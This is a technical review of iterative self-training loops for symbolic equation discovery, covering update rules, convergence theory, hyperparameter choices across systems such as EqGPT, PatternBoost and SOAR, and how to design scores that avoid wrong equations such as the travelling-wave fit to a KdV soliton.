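With unlimited samples, full replacement is better than the partial update. After three rounds of full replacement, the model generates only the correct equation, while after three rounds of the partial update, the correct equation makes up only 11 per cent of its output.

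With batches of 100, however, the first batch has a 61 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing no copy of the correct equation. The elite set might then consist of four copies of u_t + u u_x and six of u_t + u_x + u_xx. Full replacement would set the probability of the correct equation to zero. The next elite set would almost certainly contain only u_t + u u_x, and the model would then generate only that wrong equation.

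If the first batch misses the correct equation, the partial update lowers that equation's probability only from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, so a later batch can still contain it. The chance that it appears at least once in three rounds is 71 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for full replacement.

A model that is never retrained does better still. Its chance of generating the correct equation at least once over three rounds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78 per cent. Once is enough, because the program that scores the candidates can record the best one. In this example, each update before then makes the correct equation less likely. Retraining can help only if it raises the probability of formulas outside the elite set, because shifting probability among whole formulas that the model has already written cannot help it write a new one.

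### Why shared terms matter

A neural network does this because it builds formulas out of parts. Imagine a generator that makes a separate choice about each of the terms u_x, u_xx and u u_x, and that includes them as often as the five structures did at the start: 65.5, 46 and 4.5 per cent of the time. To write the correct equation it has to leave out the first and include the other two, which has a probability of

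0.345 × 0.46 × 0.045 = 0.7 per cent

Now train it fully on the unlucky elite set, which did not contain the correct equation. Six of the ten candidates include u_x, six include u_xx and four include u u_x, so the probability becomes

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6 per cent

The next batch of 100 should contain nine or ten copies of an equation that no elite candidate matched. Even a partial update with δ = 0.2 would raise the probability of generating that equation to 2 per cent. Retraining helps here because different elite candidates contained different correct terms, and the generator could combine them.

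An autoregressive network such as EqGPT's lies between this generator and the list of whole formulas. It chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so it can learn that two terms belong together, which a generator that makes each choice separately cannot. With enough training on ten formulas, it could also memorise them, and would then behave much like the list.

A result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes which terms spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for models in training. Let s(x) be 1 if a candidate contains a certain term and 0 if it does not, and let ω(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x). Then

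change in the term's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

where the covariance is taken over the old model's candidates. The general equation has a second part for traits whose value in a given candidate can change during training, but an equation that contains u_xx always will. For training on an elite set, the covariance is positive if the term is more common in the elite set than in the batch as a whole. In the large-batch example, the share of candidates with u u_x rises from 4.5 to 45 per cent in one round of full replacement. If no candidate contains a term, the covariance is zero and the term can't spread, however useful it would be.

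### Useless terms and terms that need a partner

The Price equation does not distinguish a term that causes a high score from one that merely occurs alongside the cause. Soubki and colleagues call the spread of the second kind "trait hitchhiking". They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions also changed during training, and the covariance closely matched the measured change. They used reinforcement learning, but the equation holds for any change in probabilities.

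A useless term can spread if it appears in an early good candidate. Suppose a batch contains Burgers' equation with an unnecessary u_xxx, whose coefficient comes out as zero. This candidate scores 0.880, the maximum for four terms and higher than any wrong structure in the example. Fine-tuning will then make u_xxx more common along with the three correct terms. The length penalty can reverse this only once the search has also found the shorter equation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

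The opposite problem affects terms that are useful only in combination. In large-scale winds, for example, the force from differences in air pressure and the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation almost cancel, and the small difference between them determines the air's acceleration. If the part the two forces have in common is ten times as large as the part in which they differ, and unrelated to it, each force alone explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in acceleration, but the two together explain all of it.

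A candidate that includes only one of the forces gains almost nothing in fit and loses more through the length penalty. Such candidates rarely reach the elite set, so training makes both terms rarer. If the model includes each force independently in 10 per cent of its candidates, 1 per cent contain both. If training halves each rate to 5 per cent, only 0.25 per cent do. The loop therefore moves away from the correct equation while its scores improve. An autoregressive network can learn to generate the two terms together, but only after a batch has included a candidate with both.

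### Other ways to weight the candidates

An all-or-nothing rule ignores how far a candidate is above or below the threshold. Reward-weighted regression uses the whole batch and gives each candidate a weight equal to its reward. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive the exact update, which for a search that scores complete formulas becomes

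p_new(x) = p_old(x) · score(x) / (average score)

Many versions replace the score with an exponential, exp(score / β), where a smaller β favours the best candidates more strongly. One full update of the five-structure example, with a large batch, gives these results:

| Structure | Start | Score as weight | Exponential, β = 0.1 | Best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_t + u_x | 50% | 43.7% | 13.0% | 0 |
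| u_t + u_xx | 30% | 30.3% | 15.7% | 0 |
| u_t + u_x + u_xx | 15.5% | 19.0% | 24.4% | 55% |
| u_t + u u_x | 4% | 6.2% | 34.5% | 40% |
| Correct | 0.5% | 0.9% | 12.3% | 5% |

Weighting each candidate by its score changes the model little, because a mediocre equation can score half as much as the correct one and be a hundred times as common. This weighting improves the average candidate, but an equation search needs a single excellent one. Petersen and colleagues call this mismatch the "expectation problem" and address it with risk-seeking reinforcement learning.

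The exponential rule does best here, but its result depends on β. With a β of 1, it would hardly differ from the plain score. With a very small β, almost all the weight would go to one candidate, which is dangerous if its score is an accident. Selecting the best tenth depends only on the ranking. Ollivier and colleagues emphasise that cubing every score, or applying any other increasing function, therefore leaves the elite set unchanged. An absurdly high score also takes only one place in the set. This is a considerable advantage for a score such as EqGPT's, whose scale depends on an arbitrary penalty.

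Exponential weights also favour candidates with erratic scores when scoring is partly random, for example because the routine that fits the coefficients starts from a random guess. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, while another always scores 0.75. The steady candidate has the higher average, but with β = 0.1 the erratic one receives more than twice as much weight on average. Štrupl and colleagues show that in reinforcement learning, transformations like this exponential one can change which solution is optimal, contrary to an earlier claim. If every score is exact, an increasing transformation cannot change which candidate is best. Selecting an elite set also favours lucky scores, so a program that uses either rule should score promising candidates more than once.

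### Convergence

Štrupl and colleagues prove the strongest guarantee, for reward-weighted regression. The average reward never falls from one update to the next, and the probabilities eventually concentrate on the best options. For a search over complete formulas, the improvement in one round is

new average − old average = (variance of the scores) / (old average)

so progress stops only when all the candidates that the model still writes have the same score. The proof requires positive rewards, a starting model that gives every option some probability, exact averages instead of samples, and a model that can represent any distribution. When the number of options is finite, Štrupl and colleagues also prove a rate: in the long run, the gap between the average reward and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as a quantity that loses a fixed percentage every round. That percentage is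 small when the second-best option is nearly as good as the best. In the five-structure example, the correct equation gains on u_t + u u_x by a factor of 0.905/0.80, or 1.13, per round, and would need 17 rounds to overtake it.

Ollivier and colleagues prove that, with selection by rank, the cutoff score for the best fraction of candidates never gets worse, provided that steps are extremely small and samples are unlimited. Later work extended this to steps of ordinary size. With a finite batch, improvement is only probable, and Ollivier and colleagues don't say how large a batch is enough. They also warn that full replacement tends to lose variety too early when the distribution is a bell curve.

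Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *Online variants of the cross-entropy method*, restate and extend a theorem by Costa and colleagues about the classic method with finite batches, a separate probability for each yes-or-no choice, and a constant step size. In the long run, every probability ends up at 0 or 1, so the method always settles on a single answer, though not necessarily the best one. But making the steps small enough can bring the chance of generating the best answer at some point as close to certainty as desired.

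The five-structure list behaves similarly. With batches of 100, the chance that the correct equation ever appears is 39 per cent for full replacement, 92 per cent for δ = 0.2 and over 99.9 per cent for δ = 0.05. Smaller steps also slow the search. Szita and Lőrincz call the theorem's statements "rather weak" and describe the process as a "trapped random walk". The proof hardly uses the scores. Small steps succeed because they give random sampling more time before the probabilities become fixed.

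Another result applies to any model, including a neural network. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives it from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. If a share Z of the old model's candidates reach the threshold, the share of the new model's candidates that reach it is at least

Z × (1 + the elite set's average of log [p_new(x) / p_old(x)])

Making the elite set more likely therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for its share of the model's output. If Z is 0.1, a partial update with δ = 0.2 makes each elite candidate 2.8 times as likely. The elite set's true share is then 28 per cent, and the guaranteed minimum is 20 per cent. With full replacement, the true share is 100 per cent, but the guaranteed minimum is only 33 per cent. The guarantee becomes looser as the model moves away from its starting point, a pattern that *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes to work by Qin and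 Springenberg.

This minimum concerns the average over everything the old model might generate. EqGPT estimates that average from ten formulas, and its network can change in ways that cannot be seen from those ten. These theorems don't cover that case. Štrupl and colleagues expect that, for a model of limited flexibility such as a neural network, one could at most prove convergence to a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve.

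## Setting sample size, selection, memory and learning rate

Researchers choose the loop's settings by experiment. The best evidence comes from similar loops run on graphs, programs, molecules and mathematics problems, although few of these studies changed one setting at a time. Ghebleh, Al-Yakoob and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach*, say that no simple recipe gives a good combination and that finding one takes trial and error.

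### Candidates per round

A batch has to be large enough to include a candidate worth imitating. If a share p of the model's candidates contain a useful combination of terms, a batch of about 3/p candidates has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. EqGPT's batch of 400 is therefore large enough for combinations that appear in at least one in about 130 candidates.

Only candidates that the program can score count towards the sample size. In *PatternBoost*, Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to write graphs (sets of points joined by edges) as strings of symbols. In their introductory example, only 37,000 of the 100,000 strings it wrote had the right length to describe a graph. On a harder problem, about a third of the strings were still invalid after many rounds. Adding a comma after each row of the graph's table of edges cut that share to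 between 5 and 10 per cent.

With a fixed total number of candidates, larger rounds mean fewer updates. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, ran thousands of rounds with a small, initially untrained network that built a graph by deciding on each possible edge in turn. One target was a conjecture that every connected graph with n vertices (n at least 3) satisfies

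λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

The search tried to make λ₁ + μ small, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of 0s and 1s that records which vertices are joined, and μ is the largest number of edges that can be chosen so that no two share a vertex. After 5,000 rounds, which take a few hours on an ordinary PC, the network found a graph with 19 vertices and a total of √10 + 2, or about 5.16, just below the conjectured minimum of 5.24. An earlier counterexample had 600 vertices.

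This demonstration was impressive, but the search was inefficient. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) reports that two methods that build graphs by repeated random trials refuted the same conjecture within seconds. Other researchers have still used Wagner's method productively. Ghebleh and colleagues used it to find counterexamples to 25 of 68 conjectured bounds on another eigenvalue. Damnjanović, Milivojević and colleagues list further refutations and several improved bounds in *RLGT* (2026), and their software offers the method alongside two kinds of policy gradient.

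Some evidence suggests that very large batches are unnecessary for this kind of search. *Reinforcement Learning the Chromatic Symmetric Function* (2024) used Wagner's code and found that 600 graphs per round gave results comparable to those from 1,500.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) compares rounds with batch size more directly. It tests ReST-EM, a form of expert iteration for language models. On competition mathematics, three rounds with 32 solutions per problem raised the model's accuracy to 41.9 per cent, while one round with three times as many solutions per problem raised it to 40.3 per cent. The difference is small, and each figure seems to come from a single training run, but the result favours dividing the samples among several rounds.

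### The size and make-up of the elite set

A small elite set gives a clear signal but is easy to memorise. Abolafia and colleagues kept ten programs in their priority queue, the list of best programs found so far, because the network memorised a much smaller queue too easily and a much larger one included bad programs. But they ran 32 copies of the search in parallel, each with its own queue of ten, and all of them updated one shared network. That network could therefore learn from up to 320 programs at a time, whereas EqGPT's learns from ten equations.

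The queue worked well on the problems used at the time, which were to write programs of 100 characters for 26 tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers. Each method had 25 runs per task and could try up to 20 million programs per run. The table gives the average number of successful runs per task, first on the test cases that guided the search and then with new cases added.

| Method | Search cases | With new cases |
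|---|---|---|
| Priority queue training | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Priority queue plus policy gradient | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Random search | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Priority queue training, which trains on the best programs, clearly beat the policy gradient, and adding a policy gradient to it brought no benefit. Its lead over the genetic algorithm is less secure, because the lead shrinks when testing on new cases rules out programs that worked only on the original ones. The genetic algorithm also did better on some tasks. In 4 of 25 runs, for example, it found a program that counts a given character, while priority queue training never found one. Priority queue training is still used for equations. *Automated Modeling Method for Pathloss Model Discovery* (2025), on formulas for how radio signals weaken with distance, describes it as one of three ways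 to train the generator.

Larger networks need larger elite sets. Charton and colleagues trained on 10,000 graphs in their simplest example and on about 50,000 in a harder one. They argue that a small set leads to overfitting and can contain "false leads", patterns that the best candidates share only by coincidence. The useless u_xxx term in an otherwise good equation is an example.

Training on only the best candidates may not give the best results. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) compared several ways of selecting training data for SOAR, a system that solves puzzles from the ARC collection. Each puzzle illustrates a hidden rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a Python program that applies the rule. Each selection contained at most 50 of the several thousand attempts at each puzzle. The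 table shows how many of the training puzzles a mid-sized model solved after fine-tuning on each selection, with 3,000 new attempts per puzzle.

| Attempts used for fine-tuning | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| 50 at random | 32.4% |
| 50 best | 34.3% |
| Up to 50 correct ones | 34.7% |
| 25 best and 25 worst | 36.5% |

The model without fine-tuning scored 29.3 per cent in the first comparison and 29.7 in the second, so a gap of a few tenths means little. Including the worst attempts gives a larger advantage than that.

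Copying this into EqGPT would be a mistake, though. SOAR's model receives the puzzle before it writes a program, and Pourcel and colleagues relabel the attempts before training. They run each program, record the grids it produces, and present the program as the correct answer to the puzzle those grids define, so even a program that fails the original puzzle becomes a valid training example. EqGPT's network receives no description of the data, so training it on bad equations would make it write more of them. Relabeling could work for a generator that takes data as input. One would solve a rejected equation numerically, then train the model to return that equation when given that solution.

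If one search covers several problems, solutions to the easy ones can make up most of the fine-tuning data. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most ten correct solutions per problem.

### This round's best or the best so far

The search can train the model on a good candidate in every later round or only in the round that produced it. Keeping the candidate protects progress against an unlucky batch. Abolafia and colleagues suspect that their method works because its queue of top candidates saves progress while the network explores around them. Wagner also had more success in some cases when keeping the top few graphs until better ones replaced them. Ghebleh and colleagues found that keeping top candidates mainly speeds up the early rounds.

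By contrast, *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026), which uses a policy gradient, updates its generator only on the top fraction of the current batch. This discards some good candidates, but a candidate overrated in an earlier batch cannot keep influencing the model. If a search with EqGPT's settings used a scoring program that badly overrated one candidate in a thousand, five rounds of 400 candidates would produce two overrated candidates on average, and these would stay among the ten remembered candidates until the search ended. A long memory is safe only if the scores are exact or the program rescores the remembered candidates.

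A long memory can also make a search look more successful than it is. In one PatternBoost experiment, the distribution of edge counts in the training set had two peaks after 158 rounds. The peak at 86 edges came from good graphs saved from earlier rounds. The peak at 81 came from graphs the model had just produced, which were only slightly better than those local search made without a model. The scores of new candidates therefore need to be recorded separately from those of the elite set.

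The memory can start with candidates found by other methods. Charton and colleagues spent about three months using such methods to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, and their best result was 108 points. They then trained a transformer on about a million of their saved arrangements, used its output as starting points for a simple local search, and reached 110 within a few days. In an equation search, formulas from sparse regression or genetic programming could fill the first elite set.

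Candidates from other models can help more than a model's own. SOAR's smallest model solved 14.25 per cent of the ARC test puzzles before any fine-tuning. Training on its own attempts raised this to 19.9 per cent, and training on attempts pooled from five models and all earlier rounds raised it to 33.0 per cent. Two more rounds on the test puzzles, without their answers, raised it to 36.25 per cent. Much of the total gain therefore came from pooling, which a search with a single model cannot reproduce.

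### Equal or rank-based weights

Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, argue that discarding everything outside the elite set wastes data when scoring is expensive. They retrain on everything, with weights that fall with rank:

weight ∝ 1 / (kN + rank)

where N is the number of candidates, the best has rank 0, and k controls how strongly the weights favour the top. With k = 0.001, the value in their main tests, the best 1 per cent of a large data set receives about 35 per cent of the total weight and the bottom half receives 10 per cent. The poor candidates still teach the model what a valid formula or molecule looks like. Like selection by rank, the rule ignores the scale of the score.

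Tripp and colleagues tested the idea on molecules, with a score based on how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. Each run could evaluate 500 new molecules and retrained the model after every 50. The median best score over five runs was 5.65 with neither weighting nor retraining, 5.95 with weighting alone, and 21.20 with both. Weighting a fixed data set helped only a little because it contained few good examples to emphasise. Retraining added better ones. (All the winning molecules were extremely large, which says as much about the score as about the method.)

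They also tried to recover the formula ⅓ v sin(v²), starting from 50,000 random expressions. Combining weighting with retraining again worked best. Retraining more often did not reliably improve the results, which they attribute to randomness in the search.

Tripp and colleagues' method also beat several relatives of the cross-entropy method that had ten times as many evaluations. This does not show whether rank weights are better than an elite set, because their method also used a statistical model to choose which candidates to evaluate, while the others sampled at random from the generator. Tripp and colleagues credit both differences for the result. Their method makes most sense when each score requires a long simulation or a laboratory test. For an equation that takes a fraction of a second to score, it is simpler to generate more candidates and weight the best ones equally.

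### Learning rate and epochs

Wagner chose the learning rate by experiment, balancing speed against the risk of getting stuck on mediocre graphs. Abolafia and colleagues tried three learning rates on two tasks and chose 10⁻⁴ for the other tasks.

Settings from one method do not transfer well to another. *Reinforcement Learning the Chromatic Symmetric Function* used a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.05, at least a thousand times EqGPT's 10⁻⁵, on a much smaller kind of network. The amount of training also differs widely. EqGPT passes over its elite sets 25 times in a run, while priority queue training takes a step after every batch of 64 programs, or about 300,000 steps in a full run.

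The fall in training loss on the elite set is a more useful measure of the update's size than the learning rate. In a partial update with δ = 0.2 and an elite set that makes up 2.5 per cent of the batch, each elite candidate should become 0.8 + 0.2/0.025 = 8.8 times as likely. For a formula of eight tokens, this means raising the probability of a typical token by a factor of only 1.3, because 1.3⁸ is about 8. The training loss is the average of −log p per token, so it should fall by about 0.27 on the elite set. If it falls by much more in one round, the update is close to full replacement, whatever the learning rate.

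A second way to check whether the model is learning or memorising is to hold out part of the elite set. Charton and colleagues did this and chose the number of training steps so that the loss on the two parts stayed close. In their introductory example, the loss ended at 2.07 on the training graphs and 2.09 on the held-out ones. ReST-EM similarly trains only while results on a separate set of problems improve. An elite set of ten formulas is almost too small to divide, which is another reason to use a larger one.

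### Continuing or starting again

After each round, the search can fine-tune the latest model further, as EqGPT and PatternBoost do, or retrain the starting model on the new elite set, as ReST-EM and SOAR do. In both cases, the newly trained model generates the next batch.

Under the mixture formula with δ = 0.2, a candidate that never enters the elite set keeps 80 per cent of its starting probability if every round begins from the starting model, but only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, after five rounds if training continues from round to round. Restarting therefore preserves more of what the starting model had learned, but limits how far the model can specialise. After each restart, the model has to relearn everything from earlier rounds, so it needs a larger elite set or longer training.

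Singh and colleagues used programming problems to compare restarting the model each round with continuing to fine-tune it. Both methods gave similar results on the kind of problem used for training, but the restarted model did substantially better on a different set. This is a good reason to restart a general-purpose model, but it matters less for an equation search, where the model is no longer needed once it has found the equation.

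Restarting doesn't prevent overfitting either. ReST-EM improved for three rounds on mathematics, with 7,500 training problems, but got worse in the second round on programming, with 2,342. Singh and colleagues suspect that the smaller training set caused the decline.

Charton and colleagues found it unnecessary to restart, and their experiments suggest that gains build up over successive rounds. They trained 20 transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and random choices. Two of them needed about 50 rounds to collect 10,000 graphs above a certain quality, while the others needed 120 to 200. The same two later found the best graphs, which luck in single batches would not explain. Because the models varied this much, one run is not enough to judge any setting.

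### Repairing candidates before selection

A generator often gets the overall form of an equation right but a detail wrong. Before selection, a local search can correct such details by making small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

PatternBoost depends on repairing the candidates its model generates. Its introductory problem is to put as many edges as possible into a graph with 20 vertices without creating a triangle, and the maximum is 100. Adding random edges to an empty graph usually gave about 66, and the best of 40,000 attempts had 99. Charton and colleagues trained a transformer on the top quarter of these graphs, then repaired each graph it generated by deleting edges until no triangle remained and adding random edges until no more would fit. After one round of training, 46 of the 37,000 repaired graphs had 100 edges. Without repair, the loop reached only 48 edges after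 50 rounds.

The six-dimensional cube has 64 corners and 192 edges, and any corner can be reached from any other in at most six steps. The problem is to remove as many edges as possible while keeping this true. A known construction keeps 82 edges, which was conjectured to be the minimum. The local search added random edges until every pair of corners was at most six steps apart, then removed random edges for as long as that remained true. With a transformer proposing the starting points, it found a network with 81 edges, the first progress on the problem in 30 years. In the known construction, every corner has an edge leading up and another leading down, but some corners in the new one have edges in only one of these directions.

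Results were worse on other problems. One was to find the largest number of edges in a graph without a cycle of length four. With 33 vertices, the answer is 96. In 50 million attempts, local search alone found only five graphs with 89 edges and none with more. With a transformer, the same number of attempts produced about 2,750 graphs with at least 89 edges, but the best of 40 such runs had reached only 93 by that point. A run needed 116.5 million attempts to find a graph with 96. With 40 vertices, the best result was 117 edges out of a possible 127.

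On another problem, about grids of 0s and 1s that avoid a certain pattern, PatternBoost raised the score from 641,000 to 5,101,230. A search the researchers designed by hand for that problem reached 5,200,384. When they added the 1,000 best grids from that search to the training set, the transformer led them to 41 new grids of nearly the same quality, but none beat the record.

SOAR has the language model itself repair faulty programs, by showing it each program and its output. Before fine-tuning, SOAR's smallest model solved 5.6 per cent of the test puzzles with 6,000 fresh attempts per puzzle, and 14.25 per cent with 3,000 fresh attempts and 3,000 repairs per puzzle.

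Least squares already fits each candidate's coefficients. The search could easily improve the structure too, by removing each term in turn, refitting, and keeping any change that raises the score. This would remove a useless u_xxx from Burgers' equation before fine-tuning could make the term more common. Trying to add each term in the vocabulary would help find terms that are useful only together. In the example of the two forces on the wind, only 1 per cent of the first candidates contain both terms, but 19 per cent contain at least one, so they need at most one addition. Trying every addition takes roughly 50 extra fits per candidate with EqGPT's vocabulary, so it may be worth doing only for the more promising candidates.

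Repair also makes the results harder to interpret, because the local search may account for most of the improvement. Running the local search alone for the same number of attempts, as Charton and colleagues did, tests this.

### Settings in use, and a default

| System | Candidates per round | Training set | Drawn from | Learning rate and duration | Next round trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EqGPT | 400 | best 10 | all rounds | 10⁻⁵, 5 epochs | latest model |
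| Priority queue training | 64 per copy, 32 copies | best 10 per copy | all rounds | 10⁻⁴, one step per batch | latest model |
| Deep cross-entropy method (Wagner's code) | 600 in a 2024 study | a top percentage | this round plus survivors | 0.01 or 0.05 in the same study | latest model |
| Weighted retraining (molecules) | 50 | all data, weighted by rank | all rounds | 1 epoch | latest model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 per problem | up to 10 correct per problem | this round | until validation results stop improving | starting model |
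| PatternBoost (no cycles of length four) | 500,000 | about 50,000 | all rounds | 5 × 10⁻⁴, fixed number of steps | latest model |
| SOAR | 6,000 per puzzle | 25 best and 25 worst per puzzle | this round, pooled at the end | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 3 epochs | starting model |

For a new equation search with a small pretrained generator and a fast, exact score, it is reasonable to start by sampling 2,000 candidates per round and keeping the 50 best distinct structures from all rounds so far as the elite set. EqGPT keeps the same proportion, but a set of 50 is large enough to train on 40 formulas and set aside 10. Before selecting the 50, the program should try removing each term from the promising candidates. It should give all 50 equal weight.

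Training can continue from the latest model at a tenth of the original learning rate. It should stop when the loss per token on the elite set has fallen by about 0.3, or earlier if the loss on the ten reserved formulas starts to rise. Five rounds are enough for a first attempt. Three independent runs are more informative than one run three times as long, because results vary a lot with the random start. All this would take less than an hour at EqGPT's speed.

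If scoring each candidate takes hours, testing thousands is impractical, and weighted retraining with a statistical model to choose the next candidates is a better starting point. If the generator is a large language model working on many related problems, SOAR's settings are a closer fit. SOAR samples thousands of attempts per problem, limits how many each problem contributes to the training data, and returns to the starting model before each round of training.

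## Writing a score and testing whether the model has overfitted it

Settings that make the loop better at raising its score also make any flaw in the score more harmful. Most scores for equations combine a measure of fit with a penalty for length, and some add physical constraints, but a wrong equation can do well on all of these criteria.

### Fit, length and physical constraints

A wrong structure can fit because its coefficients adjust to make up for a missing term. *SINDy-PI*, a paper on equations that contain fractions, tested this with an altered version of the KdV equation:

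u_t = −u_xxx − 6u u_x − 0.1u + 2g₀/(1 + u)

The sparse-regression method PDE-FIND had no such fraction in its list of terms. When g₀ was small, it compensated by changing the other coefficients. If u is also small, 1/(1 + u) is close to 1 − u, so the fraction has nearly the same effect as adding a constant and changing the coefficient of u from −0.1 to −0.1 − 2g₀. When g₀ was large, PDE-FIND overfitted with the terms it had.

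Noise can also make the correct equation fit badly, especially if it contains high-order derivatives. *Ensemble-SINDy* gives these derivatives as the reason PDE-FIND is extremely sensitive to noise. For example, a ripple with 1 per cent of the main wave's height and a tenth of its wavelength has a third derivative ten times as large. If the correct equation contains u_xxx, a wrong equation without it can then score higher. EqGPT's smoothing network reduces this problem but does not remove it.

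Length penalties raise the question of how much extra fit should justify an extra term. A standard answer is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower values are better:

BIC = N log(error) + k log N

Here N is the number of data points and k measures the length of the formula. With 10,000 points, increasing k by one is worthwhile if it reduces the error by just 0.09 per cent. EqGPT's score is much stricter. When α₀ is 0.2, a third term is worthwhile only if it raises R² by 3.9 per cent.

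The BIC is so lenient because it treats every point as independent evidence, and 10,000 readings from one smoothing network are not independent. This may be why the BIC had difficulty rejecting redundant terms in a test in *Discovery of Partial Differential Equations from Highly Noisy and Sparse Data* (Xu, Zeng and Zhang, 2023), which used KdV data with 100 per cent noise and only three possible terms. The related Akaike criterion had the same difficulty.

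Xu, Zeng and Zhang replaced the length penalty with a test of stability. They fitted each structure on a series of overlapping windows of the data and measured how much its coefficients varied, because the coefficient of a redundant term tends to change from window to window. They multiplied this by a measure of how much the smoothing network's output changed when it was also trained to satisfy the equation. With this score, the correct KdV structure ranked clearly first. The method requires training the network again for every structure, so it is better suited to a few final candidates than to 400.

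A strict score can also hold back the search. In *Selection of Fitness Criteria for Learning Interpretable PDE Solutions via Symbolic Regression*, Cohen, Beykal and Bollas (2025) compared three scores on the related task of finding a formula that solves a known differential equation. They ran genetic programming 50 times with each score on each of three equations. The BIC gave the best results overall. Another score also rewarded formulas whose parameters could be determined precisely from the available information. With that score, most formulas had only three or four parameters, and the search missed the exact solution to Laplace's equation, which was found with both of the others. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the score excluded useful intermediate formulas, and recommend a simple length penalty during the search and a check of the parameters afterwards. The same advice suits a loop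 that builds the correct equation out of partly correct ones.

Physical constraints include conservation laws, symmetries and consistent units. Lou and colleagues describe this part of evaluation as underexplored. A conservation constraint would have helped EqGPT in the oil and water simulation, where the fitted equation did not conserve water. But many wrong equations satisfy the usual constraints. For example, u_t + c u_x = 0 conserves the total amount of u, has consistent units if c is a speed, and has the same form at every place and time. A constraint can also exclude the right equation if the researcher is mistaken about the system, for instance by requiring conservation in a tank that leaks.

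### One soliton, two laws

The equation u_t + c u_x = 0 causes a well-known failure. The KdV equation is

u_t + 6u u_x + u_xxx = 0

and one of its solutions is a soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape:

u = (c/2) sech²[(√c/2)(x − ct − x₀)]

The hump starts at x₀, moves at speed c and has height c/2, so taller solitons travel faster. Its formula depends on x and t only through x − ct. Its derivative with respect to t is therefore −c times its derivative with respect to x, so u_t + c u_x = 0 holds exactly.

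The travelling-wave equation and the KdV equation both fit the soliton perfectly, but the travelling-wave equation is shorter, and it is the wrong one. With α₀ at 0.2, EqGPT's formula would give it a score of 0.940 and KdV a score of 0.905. A heavier length penalty would widen the gap. In *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023), separate searches on noise-free data from solitons of speed 1 and speed 5 each returned a travelling-wave equation, with a different value of c for each soliton.

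*Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (Rudy, Brunton and colleagues, 2016), which introduced PDE-FIND, recommends collecting solitons of different heights, because KdV describes them all with the same coefficients, while no single value of c fits every one. PDE-FIND recovered KdV from data on two solitons.

This remedy works only if the score combines the recordings properly. Suppose that a search has two noise-free recordings of equal size, one of a soliton with speed 1 and one of a soliton with speed 5. EqGPT's formula with α₀ at 0.2 can combine them in three ways:

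| Treatment of the two recordings | Travelling-wave equation | KdV |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficients, scores averaged | 0.940 | 0.905 |
| Shared coefficients, all points pooled | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| Shared coefficients, R² averaged over recordings | 0.651 | 0.905 |

With separate coefficients, the travelling-wave equation takes c = 1 for one recording and c = 5 for the other, so the second soliton adds no information. Pooling the points hardly helps, because the mean square of u_t is proportional to c^4.5. The fast soliton therefore counts about 1,400 times as much as the slow one, and a shared speed of 4.93 fits the pooled data with an R² of 0.989. At this α₀, the wrong equation would score higher than KdV for any pair of speeds. KdV scores higher only with the last method, which gives each recording equal weight.

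Xu and colleagues used separate coefficients in their search for the breaking-wave equation. Their wave groups contained waves of many lengths, which probably made the data less ambiguous than data from a single soliton. Still, their twelve experiments protected them less against overfitting than one might expect.

Combining recordings can also leave a trace of the wrong law. *Discovering PDEs from Multiple Experiments* (2021) used one recording of a single soliton and one of a pair, and required the same terms for both. The result was

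u_t = −0.083u_x − 5.9u u_x − 0.99u_xxx

This is nearly KdV, with an unnecessary u_x term that the single soliton introduced. The term's small coefficient is suspicious. Prediction error on new data was a weaker clue, because it was only about 1 per cent higher than for a search that did not force the recordings to share terms.

### Comparing equations with different left-hand sides

Because EqGPT puts each candidate's first term on the left-hand side, the R² values of candidates that begin with different terms measure different things.

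The contaminant example shows how large the effect can be. Take u = sin x + sin 2x again, with a flow speed of 1 and a diffusion coefficient D of 0.2, and suppose that the estimates of u_t contain an independent error with a mean square of 0.1. The scores with α₀ at 0.2 are then as follows:

| Structure | Term on the left | R² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_t, u_x, u_xx (correct) | u_t | 0.966 | 0.874 |
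| u_t, u_x, u_xx (correct) | u_x | 0.962 | 0.870 |
| u_t, u_x, u_xx (correct) | u_xx | 0.773 | 0.699 |
| u_t, u_x (wrong) | either | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The correct equation scores higher than the wrong one if its first term is u_t or u_x, and lower if its first term is u_xx. Diffusion contributes only a small part of u_t, so an error that is small compared with u_t is large compared with the diffusion term. The simplest solution is to fit each candidate once with each of its terms on the left and keep the highest score. This takes a few extra least-squares calculations, and the score no longer depends on the order of the terms.

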